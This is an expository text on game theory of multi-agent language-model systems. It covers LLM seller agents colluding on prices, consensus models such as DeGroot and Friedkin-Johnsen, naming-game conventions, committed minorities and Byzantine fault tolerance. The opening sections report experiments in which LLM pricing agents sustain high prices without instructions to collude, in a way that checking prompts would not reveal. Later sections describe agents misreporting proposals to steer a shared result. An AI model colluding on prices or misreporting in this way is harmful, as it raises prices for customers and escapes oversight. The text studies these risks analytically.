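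### Mixed markets and larger numbers

Sellers in a real market will often use different models. Lee found no significant overall difference in collusion between mixed markets and markets where every seller used the same model. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers achieved 92% of the extra profit from perfect collusion, more than all-Gemini or all-Claude markets did, while a market with one seller of each of the four models achieved only 2%. In the mixed markets, Gemini tended to keep prices high and earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a little less and attracted more customers.

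Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found larger effects from differences in patience and access to price data. Two patient agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one agent was told to prioritize immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its competitor's past prices. Both results fit the theory of repeated games, since an impatient seller has more reason to undercut its rival, and a seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot reliably punish undercutting. Pairing a model of 32 billion parameters with one of 14 billion made almost no difference, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

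In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, the price increase rose to 36% with three sellers, then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. The rise at three may partly reflect the measure, since adding sellers to a standard market of this type lowers the competitive price and raises the monopoly price. The later fall is consistent with larger cartels needing higher discount factors. But four Claude or Gemini sellers colluded successfully in Lee's markets, and in a single run by Bichler and colleagues, four copies of Gemini 3 Flash held the ceiling price from round 74. The number of sellers that can sustain high prices evidently depends on the model and the set-up.

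### Prompts and simple markets

The main objection to this research is that its results depend on prompts and artificial markets. Changing a few lines of a prompt or the format of the price history can make a market much more or less competitive, so laboratory results are weak evidence of how often real agents will collude. The artificial markets are also much simpler than real ones. Real sellers manage stock, price many products and may change prices at different times, whereas the sellers in these experiments set prices simultaneously. Real customers also do not all compare every offer.

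The results are concerning even though they depend on the prompt, because owners can try several prompts and keep the most profitable. This process can select a prompt that produces collusion even if nobody intends it. Checking the prompt for instructions to collude would not reveal the problem, because the prompts Fish and colleagues used contained none.

Evidence from real markets so far concerns older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that where two stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted pricing algorithms, but not when only one had. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms started using language models to set prices too recently for public data to exist on a useful scale.

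## Consensus as the equilibrium of a game

Colluding sellers have to agree on a price, but agents often need to agree for more useful reasons, such as when several of them estimate the same quantity for a user who wants one answer. A group is in consensus when all its agents hold or choose the same value. Agents can reach consensus by repeatedly averaging their estimates, without reasoning strategically. Averaging is also a best response in a simple game, so we can ask how good the resulting equilibrium is and whether any agent would gain by not averaging.

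### Repeated averaging

Suppose three agents estimate the probability that a delivery will be late. They form a chain, so the middle agent sees both of the other estimates, while each outer agent sees only the middle one. In each round, every agent replaces its estimate with the average of that estimate and those it sees. If the estimates start at 0, 1/2 and 1, they move to 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, then to 3/8, 1/2 and 5/8, and they all approach 1/2.

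This is an example of the DeGroot model. Agent i gives agent j's opinion a weight wᵢⱼ, each agent's weights add up to one, and the opinion of agent i in round k + 1 is

xᵢ(k + 1) = Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(k),

with the sum running over all agents j. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace the model to the psychologist John French, who wanted to measure social power, and the statistician Morris DeGroot, who wanted to combine experts' probabilities. An earlier proposal had defined the experts' consensus as the Nash equilibrium of a game of betting on horses. Averaging was easier to calculate.

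If every agent gives some weight to its own opinion, the group reaches consensus from any starting opinions exactly when at least one agent influences all the others, directly or through intermediaries. Agents that give their own opinions no weight may never settle. For instance, two agents that each adopt the other's opinion will swap opinions forever.

The speed of convergence depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix of weights. One eigenvalue is always 1, because averaging leaves a consensus unchanged. The agents reach consensus if this eigenvalue occurs only once and all the others have absolute values below 1. The largest of those absolute values, |λ₂|, is the factor by which disagreement eventually shrinks each round, and *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) gives a settling time of order 1/log(1/|λ₂|). In the three-agent chain, λ₂ is 1/2, so the gap between the outer agents halves every round.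 In a ten-agent chain, λ₂ is about 0.96, and disagreement takes about 18 rounds to halve. If all the agents see each other and weight all opinions equally, λ₂ is 0 and they agree after one round. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same conditions to language models.

Averaging can be interpreted as a game in which agent i's cost of choosing an opinion z is Σ wᵢⱼ (z − xⱼ)², the weighted squared distance to the opinions it sees. The weighted average minimises this cost, so it is the best response. One term involves the agent's own previous opinion, and *Modelling the coevolution of opinion dynamics and decision making in social dilemmas* (2026) points out that this amounts to playing a game against oneself. We can also think of that term as a cost of changing one's mind.

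Agreement on any value is an equilibrium of this game because every agent's cost is then zero. As in the earlier coordination games, the payoffs do not favour one equilibrium over another. The starting opinions and the weights determine which one the agents reach.

### Private opinions

Agents in the DeGroot model keep no attachment to their original opinions. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed this in a model they published in 1990, in which each agent has a private opinion sᵢ that never changes and an expressed opinion zᵢ that does. In *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (2012), Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren treat the model as a game in which agent i has the cost

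(zᵢ − sᵢ)² + Σ wᵢⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ)².

The first term is the cost of departing from its private opinion, and the second is the cost of disagreeing with its neighbours. To find the best response, set the derivative with respect to zᵢ to zero:

(zᵢ − sᵢ) + Σ wᵢⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ) = 0, so zᵢ = (sᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ zⱼ) / (1 + Σ wᵢⱼ).

Each agent updates its expressed opinion to an average of its private opinion and its neighbours' expressed ones, which is a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen update. As the agents repeat this update, they converge to the game's only Nash equilibrium. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that experiments with small and medium-sized groups of people support the model.

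The equilibrium is usually not a consensus. If everyone expressed the same opinion, an agent with a different private opinion would gain by shifting its expressed opinion slightly towards its private one, because the penalty for a tiny disagreement with its neighbours is almost zero. The agents can therefore agree in equilibrium only if their private opinions are the same.

Suppose the three agents in the chain have private opinions of 0, 1/2 and 1, and every link has a weight of 1. The middle agent's neighbours pull it equally in opposite directions, so it stays at 1/2. Each outer agent averages its private opinion with 1/2, so the two express 1/4 and 3/4.

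| Outcome | Expressed opinions | Cost to each outer agent | Cost to the middle agent | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equilibrium | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Lowest total cost | 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 | 5/36 | 1/18 | 1/3 |
| Consensus | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

The price of anarchy is (3/8)/(1/3) = 9/8. The outer agents compromise too little because they ignore the benefit to the middle agent. If they moved to the optimum, at 1/3 and 2/3, each outer agent's cost would rise by 1/72 and the middle agent's would fall by 5/72. The optimum therefore does not Pareto-dominate the equilibrium, and is better only if we can add up different agents' costs. Full consensus has a higher total cost than the equilibrium, so more agreement is not always an improvement.

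### The worst case with mutual influence

Bindel and colleagues proved that 9/8 is the worst possible ratio on any undirected network, where linked agents influence each other equally. The proof splits the agents' disagreement into separate patterns and compares the equilibrium with the optimum for each.

Let L be the network's Laplacian, a matrix with each agent's total link weight on the diagonal and −wᵢⱼ elsewhere. Together, the agents' equilibrium conditions are (I + L)z = s, where I is the identity matrix. Minimizing the total cost instead requires (I + 2L)z = s, because the total counts the disagreement across each link twice, once for each agent.

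The patterns are the eigenvectors of L. If private opinions follow a pattern with eigenvalue μ, the equilibrium shrinks their differences by a factor of 1 + μ and the optimum shrinks them by 1 + 2μ. For a pattern of unit length, the costs are

(μ² + 2μ)/(1 + μ)² at equilibrium and 2μ/(1 + 2μ) at the optimum,

and dividing the first by the second gives

1 + μ / (2(1 + μ)²).

The fraction μ/(1 + μ)² is largest at μ = 1, where it equals 1/4, so the ratio is at most 9/8. Any set of private opinions is a combination of patterns, and the total cost is the sum of the patterns' costs, so the ratio for the combination is at most that of the worst single pattern. In the chain, the private opinions differ from their average by −1/2, 0 and 1/2. This is a pattern with μ = 1, so even this small example reaches the limit.

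The ratio approaches 1 when the links are very weak or very strong. With weak links, agents stay close to their private opinions in both the equilibrium and the optimum, and with strong links they nearly agree in both. The bound also holds if agents attach different weights to their private opinions, or if some agents never change what they express.

Agents often have to agree on several things at once, such as a price and a delivery date, and an opinion on one may affect the other. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2025), in *How Bad Is Forming Your Own Multidimensional Opinion?*, proved that with squared distances the worst case is still 9/8, even if agents form groups that each minimise their members' total cost.

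Penalizing large disagreements more heavily lowers the worst ratio only a little. If the cost grows with the cube of the distance instead of the square, the ratio falls to about 1.09. Banihashem and colleagues showed that no convex, differentiable cost function can bring it below 2/(e ln 2), or about 1.06. All their upper bounds require mutual influence.

### One-way influence

The bound no longer holds when some agents influence others without listening to them. Suppose 100 followers have a private opinion of 0 and all listen to one leader, whose private opinion is 1 and who listens to nobody. Each follower expresses 1/2, at a cost of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so the followers' total cost is 50. The leader's cost is 0. If the leader expressed 0 instead, the followers could too, and the total cost would be only 1. The optimum is slightly lower, at 50/51, so the price of anarchy is 51. With n agents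 arranged this way, it is (n + 1)/2, which grows without limit.

A system in which many agents read the output of one coordinator may have this structure. If the leader gives just one follower's opinion the same weight as its own private opinion, it moves to 2/3, the followers move to 1/3, and the total cost falls from 50 to about 22. Bindel and colleagues proved that several versions of the problem of finding the best links to add are NP-hard.

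Bindel and colleagues also describe a tree in which the ratio grows without limit as the tree gets larger, even though each agent has at most eight direct followers. But they prove a bound for networks with equal link weights where every agent listens to as many others as listen to it. If that number is never more than Δ, the ratio is at most Δ + 1.

In the simulations in *Agent-based Modeling* (Jiang, Teng and colleagues, 2026), each of 50 agents repeatedly chose five others to listen to, and about 85% of the links were mutual. When the agents used the Friedkin-Johnsen update, the total cost averaged 1.14 times the optimum for the same network, slightly above 9/8. The total cost was 5.56 times the optimum when the language model Phi-4 wrote the opinions. This second ratio is not strictly a price of anarchy, because Phi-4 was not choosing best responses to the cost formula.

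### Consensus as a potential game

Some agents have limits on what they can accept but no favourite value within those limits. Ampeliotis and Berberidis (2020), in *Potential Games for Distributed Constrained Consensus*, model this by giving each agent i a set of acceptable values, from which it chooses pᵢ. Its utility falls with the squared distance to its neighbours' choices:

uᵢ = −Σ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖²,

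where the sum runs over the neighbours j of agent i.

Suppose a courier's agent negotiates a delivery time with a supplier's agent and a shop's agent, which do not talk to each other. The supplier can accept any time from 9:00 to 13:00, the courier from 11:00 to 17:00, and the shop from 12:00 to 18:00. All three can therefore accept any time from 12:00 to 13:00.

This is a potential game whose potential Φ is minus the sum of the squared distances across all links. When one agent moves, only the distances to its own neighbours change, so Φ changes by the same amount as that agent's utility.

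Ampeliotis and Berberidis proved that every equilibrium is a consensus under the following conditions:

- The network is undirected, does not change, and connects all the agents, directly or through others.
- Each agent's set of acceptable values is closed and convex. For delivery times, this means a single range with no gaps that includes its endpoints.
- At least one value is acceptable to everyone.

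The proof relies on Φ being smooth and concave, so it has no local peaks below its highest point. Each agent's limits apply only to its own choice, so if no agent can raise Φ alone, no joint change can raise it either. Every equilibrium therefore maximizes Φ. The maximum is zero, because the agents could all choose the same value within everyone's limits. Φ is zero only when linked agents agree, and the network connects all the agents, so they must all agree.

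An agent's best response is the acceptable value closest to the average of its neighbours' choices. Ampeliotis and Berberidis propose an algorithm in which agents repeatedly make this best response, but two linked agents never move at once, because they might just swap values. Unlinked agents can move at the same time, because the increase in Φ is then the sum of their gains.

If the courier first proposes 17:00, the supplier answers 13:00 and the shop 17:00, so the courier moves to 15:00. The supplier stays at 13:00, the shop follows the courier to 15:00, and the courier moves to 14:00. The gap between the courier's proposal and 13:00 halves each time, and all three converge to 13:00. If the courier starts at 11:00 instead, they converge to 12:00. Any common time from 12:00 to 13:00 is an equilibrium, so an agent that can influence the starting point has some power over the outcome.

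Agreement may fail if the conditions don't hold. If the supplier can't accept anything after 11:00, the equilibrium is 11:00 for the supplier, 11:30 for the courier and 12:00 for the shop. Gaps in the acceptable values can also prevent agreement. Suppose one agent can accept only 9:00 or 18:00, and another only 13:00 or 18:00. If they choose 9:00 and 13:00, they are four hours apart. Either agent would increase the distance by switching to 18:00 alone, so this is an equilibrium even though both could accept 18:00.

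Agents that choose answers from a list face a similar problem, because they can't move gradually towards one another. Suppose six agents form two groups of three, with links between all members of each group and a single link between the groups. Each agent wants to match as many neighbours as possible. If one group answers A and the other B, no agent gains by switching alone. Even the two agents on the connecting link match two neighbours and would match only one after switching.

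A designer who can choose the agents' utilities can use a potential function to steer them towards a goal. *Game Theoretic Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Wang and Cheng, 2016) works out when a designer can give agents utilities that depend only on their neighbours' actions and still make the system's overall goal the potential function. In one example, the goal is for three agents to choose action 1, and each agent's utility is one point higher when it does so, whatever the others do. This approach makes sense for a fleet of robots with one owner, but it is less useful for agents that serve different people, because no designer decides what those people want.

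### Agreement and accuracy

Agents can reach consensus whether or not they are right. In the three-agent DeGroot chain, the final opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions, with weights of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. The middle agent has more influence because both others listen to it. Suppose the true probability of a late delivery is 0.2. If the outer agents start at 0.2 and the middle one starts at 0.9, they all converge to 0.5, whereas a majority vote would have given the correct estimate.

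Adding agents may not solve this problem. Suppose 99 agents are each linked only to a central agent, and every agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with the simple average of its own opinion and those of the agents it is linked to. The central agent's starting opinion then has a weight of about 34% in the consensus. If the agents' errors are independent and similar in size, the typical error of the consensus is about 3.4 times that of a simple average of all 100 estimates.

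Even a simple average does not remove errors that the agents share, and agents that are copies of one model may share errors. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.5, the typical error of the average is at least about 71% of a single agent's, however many agents there are.

In the potential game, the accuracy of the consensus depends on the acceptable sets. Ampeliotis and Berberidis test their algorithms on locating a source from the measurements of several sensors. If each sensor's acceptable set contains the true location, the agents will agree on a point that fits all the measurements. But every such point is an equilibrium, so the agents may agree on one that is not the true location.

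### Agents that prefer one outcome

So far, the agents have cared only about staying close to their neighbours and their own opinions. An agent that represents someone may want the group to settle on a particular value. Teranishi, Kogiso and Tanaka (2025), in *Faithful and Privacy-Preserving Implementation of Average Consensus*, point out that such an agent may misreport its information to shift the average.

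Suppose three agents set a shared budget by averaging their proposals, which must be between 0 and 100. Their owners want budgets of 40, 50 and 90, and each wants the result as close as possible to its own figure. If all three agents are honest, the budget is 60. If only the first is strategic, it proposes 0 and brings the budget down to 46.7. If all three are strategic, the only equilibrium is proposals of 0, 50 and 100, which set the budget at 50. The agents still reach a consensus, but it is not the average of what their owners want. Without limits on the proposals there would be no equilibrium, because any agent could always move the average to its own target.

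When agents average repeatedly, one of them can also cheat by never updating. If all the others follow the rule and listen to the stubborn agent, directly or indirectly, the group converges to its opinion. If two agents with different opinions never update, the group can't reach consensus. Stubbornness therefore benefits an agent when no other agent tries it, much like driving straight in the game of chicken.

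*Distributed Consensus Resilient to Both Crash Failures and Strategic Manipulations* (2012) describes the same problem in the protocols that computers use to agree on a decision. A single selfish agent can manipulate a standard protocol, and if several try at once, the protocol may fail to produce any agreement. Byzantine protocols, which still work when some participants behave arbitrarily, do not prevent manipulation, because an agent can steer the decision towards its preferred value without breaking the agreement.

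In *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws* (2013), Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort give an example in which agents must agree on a price. Two agents divide one unit of a resource. An agent that receives z has a cost of (1 − z)² plus what it pays, and a leader adjusts the price until demand equals supply. If both agents state their true demand at each price, the price settles at 1, each receives 1/2, and each has a cost of 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. If one agent always asks for 1/3 instead, the price falls to 2/3 and that agent's cost drops to 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. The other agent also benefits from the lower price, but the division is less efficient. The total cost excluding payments, which only move money between the agents and the leader, rises from 1/2 to 5/9.

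Tanaka and colleagues show how payments can make following the algorithm an equilibrium. Each agent pays a tax equal to the other agents' costs, plus or minus an amount it can't influence. It then minimises its own cost plus the tax by minimising everyone's total cost. Teranishi and colleagues use this method for averaging and encrypt the messages, so agents don't have to reveal their values to one another. However, following the protocol is a best response only if the others follow it too, and a supervisor has to make sure the agents pay.

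## How groups of language-model agents reach agreement

The DeGroot averaging model predicts how quickly a group's opinions will converge and where they will end up. For groups of language models, it has predicted the speed much more accurately than the end point.

### Opinions

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* tested both predictions on groups of 20 agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents discussed topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds, and each saw only its neighbours' messages. The prompts set each agent's starting opinion and how much weight it should give its own view. Another model then scored every message on a scale from "against" to "for".

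Disagreement shrank exponentially, with a half-life close to that predicted from the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix. But the DeGroot model correctly predicted whether final opinions would be for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, about as good as guessing. The topic mattered more than the starting opinions. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin often turned against it, while groups that began against it tended to stay against it. Opinions on veganism drifted towards approval.

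A small bias can explain why the model correctly predicts how fast the agents agree but not where they end up. Suppose that in each round, each agent averages the opinions it sees, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then adds 0.01. Because all agents add the same amount, the gaps between them shrink as fast as they would without the bias, but after 30 rounds the consensus is 0.3 higher.

This drift is limited if agents stay attached to their original opinions, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. If each agent also moves a tenth of the way back to its starting opinion every round, the average stops drifting once it is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 from where it began. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), groups without this attachment compounded small distortions into a confident but wrong consensus, while groups with it stayed close to the theoretical value. Models may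 not have this attachment by default. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026), Claude and GPT agents gave almost no weight to their initial opinions when they updated, and several other models hardly changed their opinions at all.

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how individual models revised their probabilities, using eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The 73,080 exchanges covered 45 claims, some true, some false (such as that goldfish have a three-second memory) and some unsettled. In each exchange, the chat history showed the model giving a probability that a claim was true. The next message usually gave a peer's probability. Dhayalkar then calculated the model's revised probability from the probabilities it assigned to the possible digits of its answer.

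If an agent at x hears a peer at y and moves to x′, the weight it gives the peer is

λ = (x′ − x)/(y − x).

If an agent's opinion moves from 0.5 to 0.65 after it hears a peer's opinion of 0.8, it has given the peer a weight of 1/2. If its opinion moves down to 0.4 instead, the weight is −1/3. Averaging requires a weight between 0 and 1, and *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that neither the DeGroot nor the Friedkin-Johnsen model can produce an opinion outside the range of the starting ones. But when an agent and its peer were at least 0.3 apart, the agent moved away from the peer in 4.7% to 24.2% of exchanges, depending on the language model.

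Between 22% and 68% of all updates landed outside the range between the two opinions. Some of these may have had nothing to do with the peer, because the models also changed their probabilities when no peer spoke. When Dhayalkar counted only those that went against the model's drift without a peer, the figure fell to between 4% and 38%, which is still too high for averaging to describe the updates accurately.

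Dhayalkar then used the measurements to simulate populations of 10,000 agents, with each agent hearing from one random neighbour per round for 30 rounds. For four of the eight models, populations usually came to believe the false claims. The two smallest Qwen models moved towards believing true and false claims alike, so they were simply agreeing. Populations of Qwen2.5-7B believed the false claims in 83% of runs, and populations of Gemma 3 4B did so in 88%. Groups of 12 real agents gave similar results. Their average final probability for false claims was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.14 for Llama 3.1 8B.

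A model's average bias does not always predict which way its population will drift. Qwen2.5-7B's updates on false claims were slightly downward on average, but its populations still drifted upward. The bias probably varies with the opinions the agents hold, so a test of a few isolated exchanges could miss this. All eight models are much smaller than today's leading ones, which may drift less or in other directions.

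### The naming game

A convention such as a name has no right answer, unlike a factual claim, so agents only need to use the same one. Researchers use the naming game to study how conventions form. Two agents drawn at random from a population each choose a name from a list. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses a version in which both agents gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ.

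Agreeing on a name is a pure coordination game, like matching numbers from 1 to 100, so everyone using the same name is a strict equilibrium, whichever name it is. An agent that is unsure of its partner's choice does best to pick the name its partner is most likely to choose.

The experiments tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of 24 agents, with ten letters as the possible names. Each agent had a record of only its last five encounters and had no information that it was part of a population. The agents still settled on a shared name with every model, and did so within 15 rounds with every model except Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

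Populations agreed on some names more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. When the only choices were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose each about half the time, but their populations favoured M. The bias came from how agents responded to mixed experience. An agent that had chosen M when its partner chose Q, then Q when its partner chose M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing agents individually, before they had any history, would not have revealed this bias.

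Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that chance matters less as groups grow. They measured how four models respond to every possible memory and used the results to simulate large populations choosing between two words. In small groups, chance early on could lead to agreement on either word. Above a certain size, every population that reached consensus chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

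### Committed minorities

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested what happens to an established convention when some agents ignore their points and always use a different name. In human experiments, about 25% of the group had to do this to overturn a convention. For the language models, the share ranged from 2% (Llama 3) to 67% (Llama 2), depending partly on which name was already established. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name even without any such agents.

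Short memories make conventions easier to overturn. If each ordinary agent uses whichever name most of its last five partners used, and agents meet at random, committed agents can overturn a convention when they make up about 17% of a large population. Some ordinary agents meet three of them among their last five partners and switch, which leads others to switch. If ordinary agents instead knew everyone's current choice and followed the majority, the committed agents would need to be a majority. The shares needed in the experiments were much lower or higher because the models prefer particular names.

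The position of the committed agents also matters. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the simulated agents on networks. The table shows the median share of committed agents needed on their most uneven network, where most agents had few neighbours and a few hubs had dozens. The last column is a rough calculation from the neighbour counts they report.

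| Position of committed agents | Share of agents needed | Their share of all link ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hubs | 3% | About 16% |
| Random | 16% | About 16% |
| Agents with few neighbours | 35% | About 16% |

The difference largely disappears when we count links instead of agents. Hubs are effective because they take part in many encounters, so a few committed hubs can supply as much contrary experience as a much larger number of ordinary agents. However, individual models differ widely from the medians.

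### Whether the network matters

Passaro and colleagues conclude that the safety of a population depends on which agents interact with each other. Dhayalkar found that a network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average belief, and concluded that the choice of network hardly matters. The two studies measured different things, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to.

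Dhayalkar measured where the average opinion ended up. Classical theory uses connectivity to predict how fast agents converge, not where. On almost any large, connected network, DeGroot averaging leaves the average roughly where it began if agents' starting opinions are unrelated to their positions. Dhayalkar's results contradict the theory mainly because the average drifted, not because connectivity failed to predict the drift.

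Passaro and colleagues also found that the network rarely changed which word the agents most often agreed on. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs on every network. The network affected speed much more, with consensus taking up to twelve times as long when each agent had only four neighbours as when any agent could interact with any other. Gemini agents' opinions also converged faster on better-connected networks.

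The tasks also differed. A model may lean towards believing or rejecting a factual claim strongly enough to outweigh the influence of the network. In the naming game, agents gain by matching their partners, so small groups of neighbours can keep a local convention for a long time.

Memory is another likely reason the results conflict. Dhayalkar's simulated agents carried only their current opinion from one round to the next, whereas the naming-game agents remembered five encounters. When the words were "young" and "old", large Llama populations never reached consensus if any two agents could meet, but always did on two sparse networks with few or no hubs. This effect disappeared when the researchers kept reshuffling each agent's neighbours, so it depended on the same agents meeting repeatedly.

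Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, tested memory more directly with groups of ten agents. When agents had no record of past encounters, none of 45 groups reached a lasting consensus, even though any agent could meet any other. In mixed groups with memory, 21 of 126 runs ended in consensus when agents met only those with similar preferences, compared with 78 of 126 when the same number of meetings paired agents at random. Random pairing without memory did not produce consensus.

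The findings on stubborn agents are also compatible. In Dhayalkar's simulations, stubborn agents made up at most 10% of the population, less than the median share needed to overturn a convention from random positions. They moved the average opinion by at most 0.15, but they could prevent agreement. With Llama, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to zero. On this evidence, the network mostly affects how quickly a group agrees and how easily a minority can disrupt agreement, while the model usually determines what the group agrees on.

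### Following a majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied a simpler route to agreement, in which every agent can see everyone else's choice. Agents hold one of two opinions with meaningless labels. At each step, one agent sees a list of the others' opinions and chooses again. Let m be the share that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

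P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The majority force β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and as β grows, its choices get closer to the best response in a game where agents want to match as many others as possible.

A slight majority grows only if β is above 1. Suppose 60% of the agents hold the first opinion, so m = 0.2. With β = 2, the next agent chooses that opinion with probability 69%, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, the probability is only 55%, so the majority tends to shrink.

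Unanimity requires a stronger force, meaning a higher β. Even when everyone agrees, each agent chooses the other opinion with probability about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number is below one only if β is above about (ln N)/2, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below that threshold, the time to reach full agreement grows exponentially with group size.

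For most models, β also fell in larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that Llama 3 70B could reach full agreement in groups of up to about 30 agents, GPT-4o up to about 80, and GPT-4 Turbo up to about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group size they tested.

The limit seems to come from difficulty counting rather than a weaker tendency to follow large groups. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) found that models recognised a clear majority in a list of any length, but some missed a slight majority in a long list. When the prompt included the totals, GPT-4o's majority force no longer fell with group size. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 showed no decline even without the totals, so the limit may be disappearing in newer models.

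Itkin treats any majority force (β) above 1 as enough for consensus, which is a weaker standard than unanimity. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9 in groups of every size. According to the formula, about 97% of a large DeepSeek group would share an opinion at any time, but groups of more than about 45 would rarely agree completely. That is plenty for a vote, but not enough if a single dissenting agent can break the system.

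### Agreement with faulty members

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes experiments in which each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. To succeed, the honest agents all had to agree on one of their starting numbers within 50 rounds. They had no reason to prefer one number to another, so this too was an equilibrium selection problem.

Even without faulty agents, only 41.6% of groups succeeded. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B, and it fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Most of the groups that failed ran out of time. They would have agreed after one exchange if every agent had adopted the lowest number it saw, but they had no such shared rule. Qwen3-14B groups also succeeded less often when the prompt warned that there might be malicious agents (59.1%) than when it did not mention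 them (75.4%).

Adding even one malicious agent to eight honest ones sharply reduced the group's success rate. Malicious agents rarely got the group to accept an invalid result, but they often kept the group from finishing.

Computer scientists have known since 1980 how many faulty members a group can tolerate. If B agents may behave arbitrarily, including by telling different agents different things, a procedure that guarantees agreement exists only when the total number of agents N satisfies

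N ≥ 3B + 1.

An honest majority is not enough to guarantee agreement. Suppose one of three agents is faulty, and the protocol requires honest agents to keep their value if they all start with the same one. The honest agents, A and C, start with 0 and 1. The faulty agent, B, tells A that B also has 0 and that C is lying, then tells C that B also has 1 and that A is lying. A cannot distinguish this from a case in which A and B are honest and C is faulty, so A must choose 0. For the same reason, C must choose 1, and the two honest agents disagree.

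A group of four agents can tolerate one faulty member. Each agent sends its value to the other three, who tell one another what they heard. Each recipient then has three versions of the sender's value, one direct and two relayed. If the sender is honest, at most one version is false, and the majority is correct. If the sender is faulty, the three recipients are honest and have the same three versions, so they all draw the same conclusion. The honest agents end up with identical lists of values and can apply the same rule to them.

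Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, point out that the condition guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists, and that agents following a prompt may not find it. They tested Llama 3.2 3B agents in groups with 15 honest members, for which the condition allows up to seven faulty ones. With two faulty agents, only one of ten trials at the standard temperature ended in agreement.

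A classical filter raised this to ten out of ten. Before each honest agent chooses its next number, software removes the B highest and B lowest numbers from the list the agent sees, where B is the maximum number of faulty agents. For example, if B is 1, the honest numbers are 20, 22 and 25, and a faulty agent proposes 50, the filter leaves 22 and 25. Because at most B numbers can come from faulty agents, every number left lies within the range of the honest ones.

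The filter may help agents coordinate as well as protect them from faulty ones. With no faulty agents, agreement rose from 60% to 100% when the filter removed six numbers from each end, perhaps because the agents had fewer and more similar numbers to choose from. When there were faulty agents, they were easy to filter out because they were instructed to push towards the extremes. Anand and Pappas note that a subtler adversary could propose numbers inside the honest range.

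Agents may tolerate more faulty members when they can check the answer themselves. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups solving school mathematics problems often coped with up to six malicious members out of seven. This is consistent with the theorem, because an agent that can solve the problem itself does not need to trust a majority. Agents that must agree on an arbitrary number or name cannot check it in this way.

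### Private information

A group can also agree on the wrong answer because its members do not pool what they know. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All of them know three strengths of candidate B, and each knows a different one of candidate A's four strengths. Each agent therefore knows more strengths of B, although together they know more strengths of A.

Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Consilience* (2026) traces the idea to experiments by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985 and cites a 2012 meta-analysis that found human groups spend much more time on facts they all know than on facts only one member knows. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) explains that researchers can separate poor communication from poor reasoning by giving one agent all the facts and comparing its accuracy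 with the group's.

Anthropic ran this comparison with groups of four Claude agents, in 400 episodes per model. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time. Groups based on Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups based on the other models did so 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Discussion among the weaker models therefore did not overcome the misleading facts that everyone shared.

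A unanimous vote for the worse candidate is also a Nash equilibrium, even if all four agents want the better one, because no agent can change the result by switching its vote alone. An agent can help only by sharing its private fact before the vote and persuading the others that the fact matters.

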